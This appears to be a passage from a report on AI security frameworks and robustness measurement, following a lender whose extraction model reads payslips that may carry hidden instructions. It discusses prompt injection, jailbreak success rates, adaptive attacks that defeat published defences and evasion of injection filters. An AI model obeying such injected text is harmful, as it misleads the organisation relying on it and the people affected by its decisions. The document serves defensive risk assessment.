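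MITRE ATLAS lists 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026) and, according to CyberDefenders, 57 case studies. Its growth has sped up. MITRE added 36 techniques and 20 case studies in the four years and three months to September 2025, then 35 techniques and 24 case studies in the next eight months. According to Vectra AI, ATLAS already had 84 techniques by November 2025.

Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, but a new release does not always bring much new material. In the July 2026 data, the collection's last-modified date is still 27 May. In August, EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals, reported 57 case studies, the same number as in May, and 35 mitigations, up from 26 in September 2025. It also reported 170 techniques, a figure that seems to include sub-techniques. Comparing that figure with a count that excludes them would make ATLAS appear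 to have grown by two thirds over a summer.

Much of the new material concerns LLMs and agents. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, such as AI Agent Context Poisoning and RAG Credential Harvesting, and none was specific to predictive models. MITRE developed the release's agent techniques with Zenity. This focus may well reflect where attackers are now most active, but it also reflects who contributes material. A company that sells protection for agents has good reason to study attacks on agents, while fewer firms have a commercial reason to publish new ways of deceiving a credit scorer. However, the 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank for their contributions include five banks (Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered).

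The published totals do not show how many of the 57 case studies concern predictive models. They also do not divide the case studies by maturity, because maturity is a property of techniques. CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems. That is true of the Azure exercise in a sense, but the attackers worked for the organisation they attacked, so a lender would be wrong to tell its board that criminals have carried out 57 attacks on AI.

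Security teams that follow only ATT&CK will now also find some AI attacks there. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, added techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible, as well as a campaign in which attackers used AI to break into Mexican government infrastructure. For the lender, a third MITRE catalogue may be just as relevant. The Fight Fraud Framework describes the tactics and techniques of fraudsters, and an applicant who doctors a payslip is committing fraud regardless of which model processes it.

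### OWASP's separate lists

OWASP has separate lists for classical machine learning and large language models. Each list has ten entries, and each entry describes a weakness, gives example attacks and suggests ways to prevent them. The lists are much shorter than ATLAS and are meant more for people who build applications than for people who investigate intrusions.

| OWASP list | Edition | Closest entries for the payslip |
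|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning Security Top 10 | 2023, a draft | ML01, Input Manipulation Attack |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2025, published in November 2024 | LLM01, Prompt Injection; LLM05, Improper Output Handling |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 2026, published in December 2025 | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, if the extraction model had tools |

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, OWASP revised its LLM list and wrote a new one for agents, but left its classical machine learning list as a 2023 draft. That draft is still useful because the main attacks on classifiers have changed slowly. It covers evasion, poisoning, membership inference and model theft, so a lender could still use it to review a scoring model. But a draft is a weak source to cite to an auditor, and a developer who compares its date with those of the newer lists may conclude that classical models are no longer at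 risk.

Entry ML08 in OWASP's classical list, Model Skewing, describes an attacker who feeds false data about past loans into a bank's system so that the model approves risky applicants. The dishonest broker does more or less the same to this lender. NIST would call this data poisoning, and its taxonomy has no separate identifier for skewing.

The most useful entry for the payslip is LLM05, Improper Output Handling, which means passing an LLM's output to other software without checking it properly. Vassilev and colleagues discuss the same weakness but give it no identifier, so the lender can use OWASP's number in its register for the link between the two models. However, the familiar examples are outputs that another program runs as code, such as a script in a web page or a database command. A developer guided by those examples would make sure that the extraction model returned only a number,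 and "6,000" would pass whether or not it was true. The lender would have to interpret "checking" more broadly, to include comparing the income with bank records.

No single OWASP list covers the whole attack. The team that owns the scoring model would naturally consult the first list, and the LLM team would consult the second. Each team would find an entry for its own part of the attack, but only the LLM team would find anything about how the two parts connect.

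OWASP addresses this division with the AI Exchange, an open online guide to the security of all kinds of AI, from older classifiers to agents. It groups threats largely by how an attacker reaches the system, for example through the inputs to a finished model or through the development process, and describes controls alongside them. Evasion of a classifier and prompt injection of an LLM can therefore appear close together, because both attack a model through its input. The Exchange is probably the better starting point for the lender as a whole, while the short lists are easier to hand to a developer who looks after one model. Contributors can update the Exchange continuously, so a team that cites it should note the date.

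### Joining security to content safety

Neither ATLAS nor the OWASP lists deal mainly with harmful content. Security teams usually worry about attackers, and content safety teams about what a model might say to anyone, such as an insult, dangerous advice or a false promise. In December 2025, Cisco, which sells AI security products, tried to combine these concerns in its integrated AI security and safety framework. The framework uses one taxonomy to cover prompt injection, poisoning, supply chains and agents as well as harmful and deceptive outputs.

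A joint taxonomy makes it easier to record an attack's cause and harm together. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a form, and the lender's letter model writes a refusal letter containing a racial slur. If the security team records only the instruction and the content team records only the slur, the security team may close its case because no data leaked, while the content team may adjust a filter without learning that somebody provoked the output on purpose. The disadvantage of a joint taxonomy is its breadth. People who can judge whether a letter is discriminatory can seldom trace an injected instruction, and a shared list does not give either group the other's skills.

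Cisco criticises ATLAS for being retrospective and for prescribing no governance. The first complaint has long been made about ATT&CK, which records techniques that attackers have used in confirmed intrusions. Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* (2026) describes a catalogue that Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian built in response. PR3TACK lists plausible techniques not yet observed in real attacks, and gives the highest priority to those with working proof-of-concept code. Its materials cite harmful methods that remained outside ATT&CK, including the way the Revix ransomware shut down all of a victim's virtual machines.

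The complaint is weaker against ATLAS. A technique can enter ATLAS as "feasible" after working only in a laboratory, and many of PR3TACK's high-priority entries would probably meet that standard. MITRE has also become faster. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, February 2026) reported that MITRE had mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The team looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, because defending against one could block several attack routes at once.

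Even so, an attack must be shown to work and be reported before it can enter ATLAS. According to an undated MITRE fact sheet, the public site documents reported real-world cases, and MITRE is building on its experience with protected or anonymous reporting. Anonymity should help, because a bank that lost money to a doctored payslip has little reason to publicise it. But the lender cannot treat a missing case study as a sign that nobody has tried the attack. It will have to work out for itself how someone might attack a connection as specific as the one between its extraction and scoring models.

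There is a good case for requiring evidence anyway, because a small security team that tried to defend against every imaginable attack on an AI system would run out of money. With a case study, the team can see which steps someone has carried out, ask whether it would have noticed each one, and rehearse them. MITRE's earlier plugins for CALDERA, its tool for imitating attackers, implement ATLAS techniques, and Cunningham and Dotter describe newer scenarios for prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. PR3TACK is at version 0.1, and Help Net Security notes that its value will depend on what people submit.

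Cisco is right that ATLAS prescribes no governance. CyberDefenders presents this as a strength, because ATLAS describes what attackers do and leaves the choice of controls to the reader. ATLAS lists 35 mitigations, but the lender must still decide who compares the extracted income with the applicant's bank account, how large a mismatch should stop a loan, and who may overrule the check when a customer complains.

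## How robustness is measured for classifiers and for language models

The lender will want to know how easily each of its models fails under attack before it decides which checks to pay for. Its risk file probably has a "robustness" field for this. Vassilev and colleagues use the word to mean the ability of machine learning systems to withstand attacks on their security and privacy, but this meaning doesn't specify a unit of measurement.

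An entry of "95%" for the scoring model could mean that it still classifies 95% of test applications correctly after the worst change an attacker could make. For the extraction model, it could mean that 95% of attack attempts failed, and for a filter in front of that model, that the filter caught 95% of a list of known attacks. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to be robust, but does not specify which of these measures to use.

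### The worst case over a set of permitted changes

Research on evasion starts from a set *S(x)*, which contains every altered input that the attacker could submit in place of *x*. A loss function *L* measures how wrong the model's output is when the correct answer is *y*. The worst-case loss for one input is

max *L(f(x′), y)* over all *x′* in *S(x)*.

Averaging this over the test data gives one measure of robustness. Another is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which *f(x′) = y* for every *x′* in *S(x)*. *S(x)* can contain billions of changed inputs, and testers usually can't try them all, so they run an attack and count the test inputs the model still classifies correctly. The resulting share is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors.

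For images, *S(x)* usually contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount *ε*. A person would hardly notice such a change, so the correct answer should stay the same. Benchmarks such as RobustBench standardise the permitted change and the attack so that researchers can compare models.

### The certified radius

An attack can show that a model fails, but it can't show that no other attack would succeed. A certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. One widely used method for classifiers is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. The classifier runs on many copies of the input, each with different random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the most common answer wins. If *p_A* is the probability of the winning answer and *p_B* that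 of the runner-up, the winner stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

*R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))*,

where *Φ⁻¹* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *R* is the certified radius, measured as ordinary straight-line distance between inputs. With *σ* = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, it comes to 0.64. Testers estimate the two probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

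A radius of 0.64 is small for an image. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, it allows each colour value to change by less than half of one of the usual 256 brightness levels. More noise makes *R* larger for the same probabilities, but it also lowers the classifier's confidence. The certificate covers only the noisy voting procedure, so an organisation that deploys the original model without the noise gets no guarantee. The certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

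Smoothing needs only the model's outputs, so in principle it works on the lender's gradient-boosted trees, but the noise it adds gives loan applications unrealistic values, such as a term of 41.3 months instead of 36. A single distance also has to measure changes in both income and time at an address. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that certified guarantees often scale poorly to financial data with many fields and different rules for each.

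### Permitted changes to a loan application

Some fields in a financial record depend on others. A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 12% a year has a monthly instalment of about $332. If an attack lowers the instalment to $300 without changing the other figures, the lender's software can reject the record before scoring it. The attacker also can't edit every field, because borrowers report their own income and loan purpose but have no access to the credit bureau's files.

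Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much these restrictions matter. They trained a neural network, gradient-boosted trees and an ensemble on four public datasets of card fraud, online payments and loans, then attacked the same models under different rules. One dataset came from Lending Club, a US online lending platform. On roughly 27,000 test loans from it, the main attack on the neural network changed the following average numbers of predictions while leaving a valid record:

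| How the test treats the rules | Valid records with a changed prediction |
|---|---|
| The attack ignores the rules, and testers discard invalid records afterwards | 3.7 |
| The attack recalculates the instalment at every step | 2,071.0 |
| The attack also changes only the fields a borrower controls | 2,832.3 |

A validator who saw only the first row would think the model almost unbreakable, when the attack had failed because it produced impossible loans. Surprisingly, limiting the attacker to fewer fields made the attack more productive, probably because it stopped altering fields in ways that broke other rules. On the online payments data, however, the same limit cut the number of valid changes from 93.7 to 4.3, because the attacker could no longer change many of the fields the model relied on.

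The lender uses gradient-boosted trees, for which there is less evidence. The main attack in *FraudBench* follows the model's gradients, which trees don't have, so on a tree model it does nothing and the "robust" score equals the ordinary one. Zeng and colleagues do not count those results. They also ran an attack that needs only the model's outputs. On the loan data, it changed 290 of the tree model's predictions, against 2,797 of the neural network's. But they did not build the rules into this attack, so they don't report the figure that would interest the lender most, which is how many of the tree model's predictions an attack that follows the rules would change.

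Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and let attacks change at most six fields, including income, debt-to-income ratio and loan purpose. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random repaid loan above a random default. Under two standard gradient attacks, the AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.904 to 0.862, and the model predicted about 1,300 fewer defaults among some 62,600 loans. In a preliminary test with no limit on the fields, attacks of the same strength lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.78.

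The strength of these attacks is hard to express in dollars. Niewzwaag and colleagues scaled each numerical field to a range of 0 to 1 and let the gradient attacks change it by up to 0.1. If incomes in the data ran from zero to $250,000, an applicant could misstate income by up to $25,000. The raw data contain an income of $8.7 million, so the dollar limit depends heavily on which outliers the researchers removed.

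They also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. It raised the neural network's AUC on attacked loans to at least 0.952, compared with 0.903 on untouched ones. An attack should not make borrowers easier to judge, but the tests pushed defaulting borrowers towards the "repaid" class, so the model may have learned to treat traces of the attack as a sign of default. The benefit carried over only weakly to random corruption of the data, and a fraudster using a different method might leave no such traces.

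### What an attack success rate counts

These measures are hard to apply to the extraction model. A payslip can contain any text, so there is no small set *S(x)* to search and no natural way to measure the distance between a harmless sentence and an injected one. Testers instead try a collection of attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

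Published rates often don't follow this simple definition. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of them measure the share of goals achieved, counting a goal as achieved if any of several attempts worked. In one comparison they examine, one method of attacking an open model scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each goal and the second had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

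One commercial model can have several failure rates, depending on the test. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On an external benchmark of indirect injection, attackers beat the same model within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, according to figures in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). A supplier could truthfully quote any of these rates, but none is the probability of a breach at the lender, because the tests did not include its payslips or software. Scores can also run in opposite directions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published a "robustness score" in which higher is better, as VentureBeat notes. Someone comparing suppliers could therefore record a robustness score of 97 for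 one and a failure rate of 3 for another without noticing that the results are the same.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreaks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. Attacks written in less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% when a program judged them by looking for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when an LLM judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes from one model were just translations of the request back into English, which contained neither a refusal nor a useful answer.

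Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. If the true success rate is *α*, the expected measured rate is *TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)*, where *TPR* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *FPR* is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

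The lender can avoid this problem for the extraction model. The lender knows the true income on every test payslip, so a simple program can count how many incomes the model gets wrong. The letter model is harder to test, since people may disagree about whether a letter promises too much.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

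1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore be almost certain to succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low.

Real attempts are rarely independent. When some documents or requests are much easier to exploit than others, the formula overestimates the probability of success. Suppose the average rate is 1% because one payslip layout in a hundred always lets the attack through and the others never do. After 300 attempts on a randomly chosen layout, the probability of success is still 1%. Repeating the same input also doesn't help the attacker if the model always gives the same answer to it. An attacker can do better than the formula predicts by learning from each failed attempt, but will do worse if the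 lender closes the account after the third try.

Published results for Anthropic's Claude models are lower than the formula predicts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6, which testers attacked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security reports the Opus 5 figures.

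| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The gap is widest after many attempts, as one would expect if some test cases hardly ever fail. The tests differ, so the table does not rank the models. On the benchmark used for Opus 5, however, the model clearly improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which had failed within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes that model as the company's most robust so far on the external benchmark.

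The setting can affect robustness as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The lender's extraction model has no tools and a numeric output, so it is probably less likely to take an unwanted action than the graphical interface figures suggest. Those figures are little help in judging whether it would return a false number.

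One person would struggle to submit 300 loan applications, but 300 applicants could copy the same sentence from a forum. Their attempts would be far from independent, because a sentence that worked once would probably work again. The lender might see no losses for a year and then a great many in a week.

Even if the lender tries 200 independently chosen doctored payslips and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The lender's staff should keep the test files and record the model version and settings. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a success rate is specific to one session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it.

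### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks measures its robustness only to known attacks. In adaptive testing, the testers know the defence and change their attacks to get round it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adaptively tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated attacks with plenty of computing power and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defence, the attack success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adaptive attacks on the same benchmark.

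Human testers collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Automated attacks on LLMs are therefore a less reliable test than the standard attacks on image classifiers, and an LLM may withstand them only because they are weak.

The 90% figure overstates the danger from an ordinary loan applicant. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers ample resources and, in some tests, detailed feedback on each attempt, whereas the applicant sees only an approval or a refusal. They also tested defences from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved since. But their criticism of fixed tests still applies to any supplier who reports a low attack success rate without explaining how hard the testers tried.

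### The filter is another classifier

Many organisations put a filter in front of an LLM to detect injected instructions. The filter gives each document a score, and the software blocks the document if the score exceeds a threshold. The filter is therefore a classifier and can be evaded like any other. Nasr and colleagues tested four such filters with adaptive attacks, which got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

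Multiplying the failure rates of the filter and the LLM can underestimate how many attacks succeed, because an attacker can write text to get past both. If the filter misses 10% of attacks and the LLM follows 2% of those that reach it, multiplying gives a success rate of 0.2%, which assumes that the two fail independently. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters did not solve the problem, although they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

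Even without evasion, rare attacks create a problem of base rates. Suppose a company receives one million messages, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary messages:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

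Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At two minutes per alert, staff would spend 336 hours finding 90 attacks. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

This is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. In the mixture of test sets behind *From Detection to Decision* (2026), 88.2% of the examples were attacks, so more than 99% of the same filter's alerts would be correct. The real filters in the study did much worse than the hypothetical one. At thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms, they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a related problem with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. Filters with high F1 scores still flagged harmless text that used security vocabulary. A payslip with a notice about unauthorised disclosure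 might be flagged for the same reason.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 filters on the kind of text that agents receive from their tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks to get outputs certain to be harmless, then repeated the calls with attacks inserted. False alarm rates ranged from zero to more than 90%. One filter flagged about 30% of the harmless outputs in one set but would have stopped 69% of the tasks, because a task needs several outputs and a single alarm can halt it.

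Detection varied just as much from one test to another. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the filter PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in one of the agent tests. Its training data had included examples from the benchmark. The filter that did best in both agent tests caught 82.2% and 100% of the attacks in them, but only 37.7% of those in the benchmark. All these figures are for fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker would lower them. The lender would learn more from testing a filter on a few thousand of its own payslips than from any published ranking.

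### Guarantees for one kind of system and not the other

For a classifier with a fixed set of numerical inputs, a tester can sometimes prove that no permitted change will alter the result. Smoothing does this for images. The lender can use a simpler method for a single field, because a tree model's output changes only where one of its trees splits. To check whether a false move-in date could turn a particular refusal into an approval, the lender can try one date from each interval between splits. If the model still refuses the application every time, no false date can change the decision. The number of combinations grows quickly when several fields vary together, but testing a handful of fields may still be manageable.

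LLMs also have robustness certificates, but with narrower limits. SmoothLLM, a defence that alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the answers, came with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. The certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) shows that this assumption rarely holds, because attacks become gradually less successful as more characters change, and replaces the certainty of failure with a probability. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, offer a certificate for attacks that alter a limited number of elements in the input. In their tests on Llama-3, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this measured drop is not part of the certificate, which applies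 only within that limit.

No such certificate applies when an applicant can add a paragraph of any length to a payslip. A general guarantee for LLMs looks unlikely, given the earlier theoretical results on prompts and guardrails. The lender can therefore record a certified result for part of the scoring model's behaviour, but only test results for the extraction model.

The lender could test the two models together by measuring the share of refused applicants who would get a loan if they submitted a doctored payslip. This is closer to the lender's actual concern than a score for either model alone, and would be a better starting point for estimating losses. Suppose the lender adds the check against bank deposits and sends any difference above 10% to a caseworker. The false income then has to stay within a narrow band to avoid review, and the lender can test every interval in that band on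 the scoring model. The result would hold whatever the payslip contained, as long as the applicant could not also falsify the deposits.

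## What government mitigation guidance asks organisations to do

Official guidance might already call for the lender to compare extracted incomes with bank deposits, and might specify which team should run the check. Governments write this guidance in two main ways. NIST adapts a general catalogue of security controls to AI, while the British government lists duties for each stage of an AI system's life and states who is responsible for each duty.

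### NIST's control overlays

NIST's catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, contains about a thousand controls for all kinds of information systems. US federal agencies have to use it, and private companies may. Each control has an identifier, a statement of what the organisation must do, and a discussion that explains the control. Many statements contain blanks, called parameters, for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a scan. NIST also publishes baselines, ready-made selections of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

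An overlay adapts such a selection to one technology or setting. Its writers can add controls, fill in the blanks, change the wording or extend the discussion. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of them called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, lists five use cases, and NIST (2026) arranges them in four volumes in its draft outline of the first:

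| Volume | Use case | Who would use it in the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | The team that owns the scoring model |
| B | Adapting and using generative AI | The team that owns the extraction and letter models |
| C | Developing AI | The LLM supplier, and possibly the lender |
| D | Using agents, single or multiple | Nobody, until the lender gives a model tools |

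The project was renamed COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST has not changed its earlier documents.

Volume A probably suits the lender better than Volume C, the developers' overlay, even though the lender trained the scoring model itself. The outline for Volume A includes model training among its life-cycle stages. NIST plans to build Volume C from two documents on generative AI and large foundation models, which are very different from gradient-boosted trees.

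NIST assumes that any organisation using an overlay already has a security programme and has put the moderate baseline in place. The overlay adds to those controls. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST lets organisations use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so a lender that follows another security standard can still use the AI-specific text.

### One control, from the catalogue to the overlay

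NIST wrote the outline of Volume A for a workshop in January 2026. It gives sample text for 11 controls and names another 48 that NIST might include. Control RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, changes the most:

| Part of RA-05 | General catalogue | Outline for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Scan the system and its applications for vulnerabilities | Unchanged |
| Frequency | Blank, for the organisation to fill in | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk |
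| Discussion | Scanning of computer systems in general | Adds machine learning frameworks, fast-changing libraries, computing resources and model files |
| Attacks | None listed | .024, targeted poisoning; .026, model poisoning that harms integrity |

If the lender retrained its scoring model every quarter and counted each retraining as a significant change, it would scan after each one as well as at its set intervals. A typical scanner would check the lender's version of its gradient boosting library against a list of known flaws. It would not detect a broker's fictitious loans in the training data, even though the outline links the control to targeted poisoning. The link is plausible but indirect, because a scan could find a flaw that an intruder might use to get in and alter the records.

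NIST has not yet published a version of RA-05 for generative AI. Its project page has a concept paper and the predictive outline, but nothing for Volume B. The general version of RA-05 still applies to the servers and software around the extraction LLM.

That wording would have to differ quite a lot, because the lender can scan the files of a model it trained but can't inspect an LLM that it reaches through a supplier's interface. It could send the LLM test payslips with hidden instructions, or ask the supplier for evidence of testing. A rule to scan after every significant model change would work only if the supplier announced its changes.

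NIST leaves the requirement unchanged in all 11 sample controls. It fills in a parameter in one, RA-05, and changes only the discussion in the other ten. This could matter in an audit, because an assessor tests whether an organisation meets the requirement, with its parameters filled in, and reads the discussion for explanation. In the discussion of AC-06, Least Privilege, for example, NIST usefully advises giving training pipelines and monitoring agents their own accounts, limited to the data they need. An organisation could conceivably pass an assessment of least privilege without doing this. NIST may yet strengthen the requirements, since it has asked reviewers to suggest missing controls, including ones that the general catalogue lacks.

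The attack identifiers also need some work. Four of the sample controls carry .022, the identifier for evasion. They cover change analysis, threat modelling, quality metrics and the reuse of threat information, and none of them checks inputs as they arrive. Another sample control, SI-04(02), calls for automatic monitoring for evasion and poisoning, but its only identifier is .031, model extraction. A lender that searched the outline for .022 would miss it.

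These numbers come from the March 2025 taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor, newly numbered SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft has a separate index for attacks on agents, so the overlays' references may need revising before publication.

### Where the doctored payslip falls among the overlays

NIST expects organisations with several types of AI to use several overlays together, each with its own set of controls. In one of its two examples for the predictive overlay, an employer uses a predictive model to scan candidates' CVs, estimate how well each would do in the job and carry out the first screening. This is very close to the lender's business, where members of the public also supply the documents and have a reason to doctor them. An employer that used an LLM to read the CVs and a predictive model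 to rank the candidates would have a mixed system and need two overlays.

The nearest sample control is SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands. NIST advises that software should check incoming data for system-level commands, much as it would check for SQL injection. The scoring model's intake would always pass this check because the hidden instruction reaches only the extraction model, which belongs under Volume B.

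Two of the 48 controls without sample text look more promising. In the general catalogue, SI-10 requires an organisation to check the validity of inputs it specifies, and SI-15 requires it to check that a program's output matches the expected content. The deposit check could come under SI-10, as a test of what the scoring model receives, or under SI-15, as a test of what the extraction model returns. Each team might therefore assume the other has done it. SI-10 is probably the better place, because the check then protects the scoring model whichever program supplies the income figure.

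All this depends on text that NIST has been slow to release. It first hoped to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The outline moved the date to the third quarter, ending in June. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) then reported that NIST's Victoria Pillitteri expected the predictive draft in the summer. When NIST last updated the project page, on 20 October, the page still had no draft, so a lender that claims to follow COSAiS is following an outline for now. NIST intends to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it has the resources.

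### The Cyber AI Profile

The overlays are for people who put individual controls in place. NIST is also writing a broader document for people who run a whole security programme, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, or NIST IR 8596. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft in December 2025. The draft builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 outcomes under six headings: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each organisation decides how to achieve an outcome, such as having assessed critical suppliers before buying from them.

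For each outcome, the draft has advice under three "focus areas":

- Secure covers the protection of an organisation's own AI systems, including their data and supply chains. The doctored payslip belongs here.
- Defend covers the use of AI for security work, such as sorting alerts, and the risks of relying on it.
- Thwart covers resistance to attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails to the lender's staff.

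The three areas do not separate predictive AI from generative AI. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave AI undefined. Their examples include LLMs, prediction systems and search engines, and their list of techniques includes decision trees. Both of the lender's teams would therefore use the same 106 outcomes, with notes where one kind of AI needs something extra.

Each focus area also has a priority rating for each outcome. A 1 means high priority, to tackle as soon as resources allow, and a 2 comes next. A 3 is "foundational", which means generally important but less urgent. The draft gives these ratings to five outcomes in risk assessment:

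| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and record threats (ID.RA-03) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Record the likelihood and impact of attacks (ID.RA-04) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assess and track changes and exceptions (ID.RA-07) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Handle reports of vulnerabilities (ID.RA-08) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Assess critical suppliers before buying (ID.RA-10) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The last row is surprising for a lender that buys its LLMs. The draft explains that standard cybersecurity practices apply, so a firm that already assesses its suppliers well has little to add. A firm that doesn't assess them well could easily conclude from the 3 that it can wait.

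Megas and colleagues name specific attacks in some of the outcomes. Under ID.RA-04, they list adversarial input, data poisoning and data leakage alongside problems that need no attacker, such as drift, in which the relationships a model learned gradually stop holding. Under ID.RA-02, which concerns threat intelligence, they give the LLM team a practical pointer that new jailbreaks and prompt injections are likely to appear in AI research before they reach the usual security channels. More useful to the scoring team is the warning under ID.IM-01 that accuracy is often a poor indicator of a model's performance, so evaluators should choose measures that suit the organisation's goals.

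The outcome closest to the payslip problem is GV.OC-05, which has a 1 under Secure. Under this outcome, organisations should identify the business results that rely on AI and tell the relevant teams about those dependencies. If the lender did this properly, the scoring team would learn that an LLM now supplies the income field. That would be an improvement, because the team might otherwise think a caseworker still typed it in. But the draft does not say that anyone should verify the figure.

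### What NIST may change in the profile

NIST may remove the priority ratings. Its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public session in April, lists removal as the preferred option. NIST argues that priorities differ between organisations such as a hospital and a shop, that the ratings could conflict with those in other profiles, and that AI changes too fast for them to last. It also worries that a security manager would struggle to get funding for something NIST had rated 3, even if it was critical to that organisation.

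These are fair objections, but without the priorities a small lender would face 106 outcomes with no official suggestion about where to start. According to the essay, NIST also considered replacing the priorities with a scale showing how far AI changes the usual security work for each outcome, from minimal to substantial. A lender with both kinds of AI could have used the scale to find where its existing programme falls short, although a single rating would still have had to cover both the scoring model and the LLMs.

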